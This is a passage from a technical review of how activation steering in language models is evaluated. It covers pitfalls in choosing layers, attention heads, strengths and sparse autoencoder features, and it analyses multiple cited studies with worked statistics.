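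The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended answers can also occur with fine-tuning. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the sycophancy questions, the change didn't carry over to open-ended answers, whereas the steering vector's effect did.

### Effects over a whole text

The remaining assumption is that steering lasts through a full answer without making the answer worse. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested this on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property, they built a difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts, without using answer letters. Hundia and colleagues also had to build their vectors without answer letters when they moved to free text.

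Braun and colleagues could steer the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries on all three datasets and at every model size. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles, the average sentiment score rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Toxicity was harder to induce, probably because of the models' safety training. It generally appeared only at strengths of about 2 and above, where the quality of the text had already dropped sharply.

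At steering strengths above about 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts in their summaries that suited the steering. When Braun and colleagues steered towards positive sentiment, for example, the models added good news that wasn't in the article. At still higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words associated with the steered property. The topic score rose up to strength 2 and then fell at strength 5 because the text had broken down. Larger models withstood steering better.

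Braun and colleagues chose middle-to-late layers by rule of thumb and didn't compare them with a multiple-choice ranking, so their experiment shows that good control of free text is possible, but not that a multiple-choice score would identify the layers that give it. It also shows why choosing a strength is different from choosing a layer. An invented fact in a summary doesn't affect the logits of two answer letters, so a multiple-choice score can keep rising with strength after the writing has started to fail. Panickssery and colleagues had the same problem with larger multipliers, and limited their range after evaluations by GPT-4 and human readers showed the text getting worse.

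## Effects on one prompt and effects on average

The quickest way to test an intervention's effect on free text is to try it on one prompt and read the answer. A researcher can test ten candidates in a few minutes. A dramatic change in the answer is persuasive, but it may be peculiar to that prompt, and trying several candidates makes a misleading success likely.

### What one success is worth

Suppose a researcher tries ten steering vectors on one prompt, and each vector produces the desired behaviour on only 30% of prompts, too few to be much use in general. If the vectors succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The chance that at least one looks successful is therefore about 97%, and on average three will.

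Testing on one prompt is also a poor way to find a good vector. Suppose one of the ten vectors works on 80% of prompts and the other nine each work on 30%. A researcher who picks at random among the vectors that succeed on the one prompt will pick the good one only about 26% of the time. If the researcher instead tests each vector on ten prompts and requires at least eight successes, the good vector passes 68% of the time, and the chance that any of the other nine passes is 1.4%.

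Real candidates are rarely independent. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found that vectors from neighbouring layers pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of up to 0.92 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Such vectors will tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten candidates always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a misleading success would fall to 30%, but the prompt would give no basis for choosing between them.

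A success rate of 30% is higher than the average rates reported in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). Fan, Cheng and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it included the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently, and they left out pairs of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer already passed. Depending on the model and the type of vector, between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, averaged over a range of strengths that included many too weak or too strong. At those rates, ten independent attempts on one prompt would have a 68% to 93% chance of at least one success.

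Fan and colleagues also found that the range of effective strengths varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. A strength tuned on one prompt may therefore have no effect on another, or make the answer incoherent.

The best layers vary between prompts too. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered two 8-billion-parameter models on yes/no questions about six traits by adding vectors at three layers at once. For each question, they tried every combination of three layers and found the one that most increased the probability of the target answer. That combination can't do worse than a fixed set of three layers, so its advantage is weak evidence that different questions need different layers.

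They also trained a small network to choose the layers from the question's text alone, and its results are more convincing. For Llama 3, its choices beat the best fixed set on five traits and tied on the sixth, even though the fixed set was chosen using the answers to the test questions. For the other model, Aya Expanse, its choices did better on three traits, tied on one and did worse on two, with only 8 to 32 usable questions per trait.

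### How a positive average can hide reversals

Averaging over many prompts guards against a lucky success, but it can hide prompts on which the intervention backfires. If the effects on individual prompts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share below zero is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When μ is 0.43σ, the intervention backfires on about a third of prompts. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.045σ, so this average would still be more than nine standard errors above zero. Testing more prompts would shrink the standard error, but the intervention would still backfire on about a third of them.

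Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that such reversals are common. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes to its own goals, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used one layer per model because the best layer on average was nearly the same for every dataset.

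For each question, they measured the logit difference m at seven strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. They called its slope the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is

s = Σ λ_k m_k / Σ λ_k² = Σ λ_k m_k / 7

A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength raises the logit difference by about 2. If the slope is negative, steering towards the behaviour makes the model favour it less.

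Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, where steering had the reverse of the intended effect, and in several datasets these were almost half of the questions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also reverse about half, so in those datasets the direction of the effect on any one question was close to random. The slopes formed a single broad cluster for one corrigibility dataset, which had a high median slope, but two clusters for myopia, both some way from the myopia median.

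The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour and, on datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, which of those did. The vectors still tended to move the models more easily towards "Yes" than "No". They also worked better towards B on the corrigibility dataset and towards A on one about self-awareness. Balancing the examples hadn't removed these biases, and correcting for the letter that a model prefers before steering wouldn't either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. On some datasets, the letter and the "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between questions, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

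A letter bias can produce two clusters. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference through the meaning of the desired option, and also favours the letter B by 1.5. Questions with the desired option under B gain 2, and those with it under A lose 1. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is +0.5, but the effect is reversed on half of the questions. Reassigning the letters, as Gao and colleagues did, would reveal the bias. Splitting the existing results by letter would also reveal it, without running the model again.

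Tan and colleagues then built vectors under one prompt and tested them under another, adding instructions such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Across datasets, steerability under the original and changed prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Vectors that worked under the original prompt therefore usually worked under the new one, but the effects were weaker on average, and some datasets were far from the trend.

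Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model's behaviour differed more between the two prompts (ρ = −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The relationship is weak, but it is a problem in practice because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

All of these reversals are changes in logits on multiple-choice questions. A negative slope doesn't necessarily change which letter the model chooses, and it is uncertain evidence about what the model would write. The free-text experiment by Fan and colleagues doesn't show whether steering reverses what the model writes, because their judge put every coherent answer without the concept into one category, whether steering had no effect or the opposite effect.

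### Seven ways to build the same vector

Better training examples might make steering more reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. They varied three parts of the prompts used to build the vectors:

- an answer letter or word already filled in;
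- an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour;
- five worked examples that showed or avoided it.

These parts give seven combinations, because the positive and negative prompts would be identical without at least one of them. For each combination and dataset, Braun and colleagues built a vector from 250 pairs of prompts. They applied it at strength 1 and measured the change in logit difference on 500 new questions, whose format was the same for every combination.

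All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. About a third of the questions moved the wrong way. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, breaks the results down further:

| Datasets | Average change in logit difference, by prompt type | Share of questions reversed, by prompt type |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Positive for every type | 29% to 43% |
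| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some types | About half |

The reversal rate varied more between behaviours than between prompt types, ranging from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. Even with the most reliable prompt type, the vectors reversed about one question in ten on average across the six most steerable datasets.

Vectors built in different ways often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average effects still tended to correlate across datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the effects of vectors built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with those of many other vectors. Two vectors can therefore be equally good on average but help with different questions, so comparing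 them on one question would mostly show which vector works better for that question.

Braun and colleagues could partly predict reliability from the activations used to build the vector. For each training pair, they took the difference between its two activations and measured the cosine similarity between that difference and the steering vector. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets with higher average similarity, probably because an average of differences that point in many directions represents few of them well.

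This measure needs a reasonable number of examples. If N differences have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of c with one another, their average similarity to the steering vector is

√(1/N + (1 − 1/N)c)

Four unrelated differences (c = 0) would score 0.5 because each one is part of the average. With 250 unrelated differences, the score would be 0.06.

The separation index d′, which measures the distance between the two groups of activations relative to their spread, also predicted reliability in this experiment. Later evidence is mixed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports consistent correlations between separation and steerability across model families, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) calls separation a poor predictor.

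Using more examples makes the vector's direction more stable. In Braun's thesis, vectors built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs on most datasets. *VSPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour. Its scores for expertise rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. When Braun used instructions without filling in the answer, ten pairs were enough to reach 0.95 on most datasets. But those vectors were no more effective overall, so a stable direction does not show that the effect is reliable.

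### When one example is enough

A vector trained on a single prompt can sometimes work on many others. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained a vector on one simple arithmetic prompt, and the vector made a small Qwen model reason step by step. It raised accuracy on other instances of the same task from 11% to 63%.

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, studied how well steering vectors transfer between images. They measured the percentage of model-written captions that mentioned objects not in the image. It was 53.0% without steering and 47.8% when they trained a new vector for every image. A vector trained on one randomly chosen image and applied to 500 others gave 51.4%, with a spread of 3.11 points.

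The average improvement of 1.6 points is about half the size of that spread. If the spread is a standard deviation across training images, and the results follow a bell curve, about 30% of the images would produce vectors that make hallucination worse. The average result is evidence that some of the effect transfers, but a vector trained on one random example could reduce hallucination or increase it.

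Shi and colleagues therefore had the model answer each question in a pool several times, scored the answers, and chose the question with the most variable scores as the training example. If an answer is either right or wrong and the model is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. For such a question, the model can plausibly produce both good and bad answers to train on. They then optimised the vector to make the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, while keeping the vector close to a reference direction. A vector built this way reduced hallucination and improved safety across several benchmarks.

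Both experiments depended on the later prompts being similar to the training example. Mack and Turner trained and tested on the same arithmetic task, and Shi and colleagues found that vectors transferred between tasks that shared an aim and a pattern of response. One prompt was enough to build these vectors, but selecting it required answers to many other questions, and the evidence that the vectors worked came from testing them on many more prompts.

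### What to report besides the mean

Two candidates can have the same average effect but very different reliability. In this invented example, the desired option is A on half the questions and B on the other half. Effects within each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Vector 1 | Vector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect when A is the desired option | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average effect when B is the desired option | 0.5 | 2.0 |
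| Overall average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation across all questions | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Share of questions reversed | 16% | 49% |

A researcher who reports only the overall average would treat these vectors as equivalent. A fuller summary would also include the spread of effects across prompts, the share of prompts where the effect went the wrong way, and the average effect for the worst group of prompts.

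Researchers should report some measure of size alongside the share reversed, because the share counts a change of −0.01 and a change of −3 equally. Measuring the share also takes a fair number of prompts. If an intervention reverses 10% of prompts, a test of 30 still has a 4% chance of showing no reversals. For free text, researchers should generate several answers per prompt both with and without the intervention, because with only one of each, an ordinary difference between two samples can look like a reversal.

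The worst group is informative only if the researcher chooses the groups in advance, for example by answer letter, system prompt or topic, and makes them large enough. Suppose an intervention has a true average effect of 0.5 in each of 20 groups of ten prompts, and effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest group average would be about −0.1 by chance alone, so the intervention would appear to harm that group.

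## Probe accuracy as a guide to where to intervene

Scoring a vector by multiple choice, or by its effect on one prompt, means running the model with every candidate in place. Probing is cheaper. One run of the unmodified model on each labelled example gives the activations at every layer, and the researcher trains a probe on each layer's activations and steers where it is most accurate. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, chose their layers this way. The practice rests on an argument with three steps:

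1. A probe can read the concept from the activations at this layer.
2. The model therefore uses the concept at this layer.
3. Adding the probe's direction at this layer will therefore change what the model writes.

### When the probe does the work

High probe accuracy may not show that the activations encode a property, because the probe can learn the task itself. A probe trained to label parts of speech, for example, could score well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without reading any grammar from the activations. Testing it on new sentences wouldn't reveal this, because the same words appear in them.

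Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking probes against a control task. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels the whole text accordingly, so "walk" has the same label wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points.

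Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech labels were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for steering researchers, who mostly use linear probes. But high selectivity is evidence only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

### Information the model doesn't use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the information a probe could read from a model's activations to test whether the model used it. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the last layer's activations, and repeated this with new probes trained on what was left until none beat guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations.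 As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal, in a test where it could see the words themselves.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
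| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points. They suggest that BERT uses the boundaries in earlier layers, which is plausible because information can stay readable in the residual stream long after the model last uses it.

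They also report almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it, but this result is less secure. The probe for named entities is the most accurate, yet it beats guessing by only 7 points. Ranking the six properties by their margin over guessing instead gives a correlation of 0.77. Six properties are too few to settle the question, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are still a clear case of information that a probe can read at a layer but that isn't needed there.

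### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method for steering where probes are accurate, which works on individual attention heads instead of whole layers. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, and they used probes to choose which of these to steer towards truthful answers.

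They took 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from the TruthfulQA misconceptions dataset, with each answer labelled true or false. They recorded every head's output at the last token of each pair, trained one probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs, and measured its accuracy on the rest. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many did no better than chance. They then steered only the K heads with the most accurate probes, adding

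α σ θ

to each head's output as the model wrote each token. Here θ is the steering direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. A sweep over generated answers led them to K = 48.

The method worked well in free text. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues also compared several choices on the original LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each:

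| Heads steered | Direction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.5% |
| Heads with the most accurate probes | Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Heads with the most accurate probes | Difference in means | 42.3% |
| All heads | Difference in means | 35.4% |

Steering 48 heads chosen using probes beat steering all 1,024, but steering fewer heads may simply do less damage, whichever heads they are. The result therefore doesn't establish that the probes identified the right heads, and a random set of 48 would be a better comparison. The table also shows that steering along the probe's own direction achieved only 36% of the gain from using the difference in means at the same heads. Li and colleagues therefore used probes to choose the heads and the difference in means as the direction.

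### Why the best reading direction steers poorly

A probe is most accurate when it gives little weight to noisy parts of the activation, even if the model uses those parts. Suppose the mean activations with and without a concept differ by 1 on each of two coordinates. Within each group, the variance is 1 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on the second. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are 1 and 100. If later layers use only the first coordinate, a step along the probe's direction moves that coordinate by 1% of the step's length, while a step along the difference in means moves it by 71%.

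The recorded activations would be identical if later layers used only the second coordinate, so no probe trained on them could reveal which direction steers. (There is a general proof that observational scores of this kind don't determine the effects of interventions.)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the conflict on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions

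w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the classifier's, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally, so no direction could win just by pushing harder.

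The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered better than either in the main test. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations. The experiment measured steering by the margin between true and false listed answers and by the log-odds of positive against negative words, so it didn't test written answers. Its results agree with the *AxBench* results for free text, where the linear probe also detected well but steered poorly.

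Some concepts may have no direction that steers them well. Von Rütte and colleagues studied appropriateness, which they defined as refusing toxic requests and answering the rest. Probes detected it with about 90% accuracy in late layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and 85% in Mistral 7B Instruct, even though Mistral complied with 89% of the test prompts, including toxic ones. Steering failed to produce appropriateness and affected compliance instead.

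### Too many accurate heads

A researcher can avoid the direction problem by using probes only to choose where to intervene, as Li and colleagues did. This works only if accuracy differs clearly between places. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) found that it often doesn't. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy on every head of three models, and heads throughout the network had high accuracy. Small differences in accuracy between good heads are also hard to measure. Li and colleagues had about 1,180 held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of at least 1.1 points, and the order of heads within a point or two of each other is largely due to chance.

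Tallini and colleagues propose LocUS to find heads that write the concept into the residual stream. A model's final matrix has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. LocUS collects the directions for words associated with the concept, such as "stupid" and "hate" for toxicity, and measures how much of each head's output a few of these directions can reconstruct. It keeps heads that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, which left 32 to 49 of about 1,000 heads. The full method also restricts the steering vector to these word directions, but they tested the choice of heads separately. The table shows the share of toxic answers when they steered equal numbers of heads chosen each way.

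| Model | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe accuracy | Heads chosen by word directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.1% | 33.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama 8B | 13.2% | 14.5% | 1.6% |

Steering the heads with accurate probes increased toxicity in two of the three models. The comparison somewhat favours the word-based choice, which damaged fluency more. On Mistral, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 7.2 to 13.0 with the word-based heads and to 8.1 with the accurate-probe heads. The word-based choice also had a large advantage for sentiment, but its advantage mostly disappeared for sycophancy, where the two choices scored almost the same on Mistral and Llama. Word directions probably suit toxicity and sentiment because particular words express them.

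Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They could read from most heads whether a model was about to answer a problem correctly. Yet inference-time intervention lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three problem sets. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 42.4% to 23.6%. Their own method, which picks eight heads by their predicted effect on the logits of the first token, raised accuracy in all nine combinations.

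They also steered eight random heads from the same layers on MATH-500, with the same directions and strength. Accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 45.0% with the selected heads and 40.8% without steering, so the choice of heads matters. The failure of inference-time intervention is harder to interpret because Dutta and colleagues steered along the probe's direction in that test, so poor directions, rather than the choice of heads, could have caused some of the harm.

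### The layers best for reading and for steering

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared whole layers in three omni-modal models, which accept text, audio and images. They measured how well a linear probe could read emotions at each layer. They also steered the models towards an emotion at one layer at a time, and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability of that emotion in the models' text.

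| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best layers are 7 to 10 apart, but the correlations are all positive. Layers with better probes tended to steer better, and the layer with the best probe was still a poor choice. (Wang and colleagues number layers from 0, so layer 27 of Qwen is its last.)

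Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary probing. For Qwen, the reading score came from probes that Wang and colleagues trained on audio or images and tested on text. Layer 27 is therefore where probes transfer best between media, and a probe trained and tested on text might have peaked elsewhere. In MiniCPM, steering towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect (+0.022, 95% interval −0.064 to 0.122). When steering barely works, one layer may show the largest effect by chance.

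Wang and colleagues also say that steering in the right zone is about 26 times as strong as steering at the layer with the best probe. The figure comes from steering Qwen towards joy on 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |

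The ratio of 26 compares the effect of intervening at four layers (0.549) with the effect at layer 27 alone (0.021). Each of the four layers received a push of the same relative size as the single layer did, so the total intervention was much larger. Comparing single layers gives 0.152 against 0.021, a ratio of about 7, and both intervals include zero. This ratio is also unstable because its denominator is so small. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.10, well inside its interval, the ratio would be 1.5.

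Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers. But in absolute terms, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for 0.131 of the total difference of 0.528, or about a quarter. The rest came with the extra layers.

Their sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence that the choice of layer matters. With 100 answers per setting, steering towards joy had its largest effect at layer 18 (+0.194) and almost none from layer 25 onwards. A vector added at the last layer can only shift the logits directly, because no later layers process it.

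This suggests correcting probe accuracy for depth. Wang and colleagues propose that the effect of steering at layer L is proportional to

max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

so a good layer needs a probe accuracy above a threshold θ and more than τ layers after it. With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula put the best steering layer at 20 for Qwen, which is correct, and at 16 for Phi-4, one layer too late. For MiniCPM it gave layer 10 when the measured best was 19. Fitting two numbers to match one peak makes the two successes weak evidence, and the failure shows that the correction can't be relied on for a new model.

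### Near zero in one setting, 0.64 in another

Speech recognition has an objective measure of performance, the percentage of words a model gets wrong. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech models that make more errors for some groups of speakers. They built vectors pointing from the group with more errors towards the group with fewer, using either the difference in means or a probe's weights, and added them at various layers. Then they compared each layer's probe accuracy with the largest reduction in errors from steering at that layer.

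For speakers' sex in the Whisper model, the Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers was 0.004 when steering with the difference in means and −0.29 when steering with the probe's direction. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. For speakers' age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64 with the difference in means, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. On a second set of recordings, the correlation for age in HuBERT was 0.51 when steering with the probe's direction.

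The steering benefits behind these correlations were all small. Among 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second test, the largest reduction was from 11.96% to 11.27% of words. Noise in such small effects tends to pull a correlation towards zero, so the Whisper result may understate the relationship. Even so, a researcher could not have known before steering that probe accuracy was a good guide for HuBERT and a useless one for Whisper.

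Bourrel and colleagues also tested a related shortcut, steering the model and then using a probe to check whether later activations had moved towards the target group. In one setting on a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as women's from 8% to nearly 100%. But at the last layer the share was 41%, compared with 40% without steering, and word errors rose slightly. In Whisper, a similar shift lasted to the final layer, where the probe classified 97% of recordings as the target group, but steering reduced word errors by only 0.24 points.

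### When later layers undo the change

A language model shows a fading effect similar to the one in Wav2Vec2. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after every sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They chose layer 9 by probe accuracy, and linear probes there predicted the ratings closely. But adding the probe's direction at a single layer had no lasting effect on the ratings, because later layers corrected for it. Steering a span of seven layers did have a lasting effect.

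A difference in means worked at a single layer, so the probe's direction was at least partly at fault. A researcher who had tested only that direction at one layer could have concluded that the model doesn't use the information there. The probe's direction had a larger effect over seven layers, but it also changed the ratings of other emotions more than the difference in means did.

### Using accuracy for a shortlist

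Low probe accuracy is more informative than high accuracy. If a well-trained linear probe does no better than chance at a layer, the average activations with and without the concept must be close together relative to their spread. A difference in means from that layer would be mostly sampling noise, so the researcher can reasonably drop the layer.

Probe accuracy can be used to shortlist layers for steering, provided the list is long enough. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy rose with depth up to layer 27, so the best steering layer, 20, ranked eighth of 28. Testing the eight highest-ranked layers on generated answers would have found it with less than a third of the work of a full search, whereas testing only the highest-ranked layer would have shown almost no effect. For age in HuBERT, testing the layer with the highest accuracy and its neighbours would have been enough.

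Shortlisting candidates by probe accuracy saves little work when most of them have similar accuracy, as attention heads do. It can also mislead when a concept stays readable in late layers after the model has stopped using it, or is readable at every layer, including early ones where steering has no effect. The separation index that Hundia and colleagues used is also computed from recorded activations, but it is a better guide to which layers to intervene on.

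*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses layers for monitoring and steering separately. It uses a detection score to pick a single layer for monitoring. For steering, it adds a difference-in-means vector at each layer in turn, measures the effect on transcripts without the behaviour, and picks the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

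## Choosing sparse autoencoder features by what activates them

Training a probe takes labelled examples. An SAE learns its directions without any, so the researcher has to work out which of its thousands of features is useful. The usual way is to look at the text on which each feature is active. The conflict between reading and steering that affects probes can also arise here, because an SAE uses different weights for each. With x for the model's activation vector, the encoder and decoder are

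a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where a holds the features' activations and σ sets most of them to zero. Feature i is active when x lines up with row i of W_enc, but steering with feature i adds column i of W_dec. Training adjusts both so that x̂ reconstructs x. It doesn't optimise what the model writes after someone adds one of the columns.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually have a language model write the labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure of SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. A judge model reads 15 passages of 21 tokens each, selected for high activation of the feature, with the active tokens marked. It writes a short description, such as "terms related to gravitational lensing and its effects in cosmology". It then reads 14 new, unmarked passages, four chosen because they activate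 the feature and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The feature's interpretability score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct.

If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge that always answered "none" would score 71%. Even a perfect score shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active, because the procedure never amplifies the feature.

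A researcher who has examples of the concept can skip the labels and compare activations on text with the concept (A) and without it (B). *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives the formula for one such score, which an earlier steering method used:

s_i = |mean_A − mean_B| / (variance_A + variance_B)

This score depends on the scale of a feature's activations, because variances are in squared units. If two features separate the texts equally well but one has activations ten times smaller, that feature scores ten times higher. A better measure of separation would not necessarily select better features for steering. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that features chosen for how well they detected a concept steered no better than features chosen by label.

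### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent test 250 features from Gemma-2-2B and describe what kind of text activated each one and which tokens became more likely when it was amplified. Both descriptions passed the accuracy checks for 215 features, and the researchers then used a language model to help compare the two descriptions of each.

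| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features | Text that activates the feature | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | The word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

A label based on activating text would therefore describe the effect only inexactly for about 71% of these features, though it would seldom be completely wrong. For example, steering with the tourism feature would produce the names of destinations, which might be close enough to what the user wanted.

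### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features separate input and output scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction favours most, which they found by multiplying the direction by the model's final matrix. For the input score, they took up to 100 passages on which the feature was strongly active and found the token in each on which it was most active. The input score is the share of those tokens that are among the 20.

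For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and combined its rank r and probability p, with |V| for the size of the vocabulary:

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

Gemma 2's vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is very close to 1 for any token likely enough to affect the score much. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in probability of the most likely listed token.

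One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It activates on the word "primary", and its list consists of forms of that word. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list includes forms of "hair". With this feature amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

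Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 6,800 in all. Most had an input score or an output score near zero, or both. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. The few features that scored high on both often had odd effects when used for steering. Steering with one whose top tokens were forms of "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

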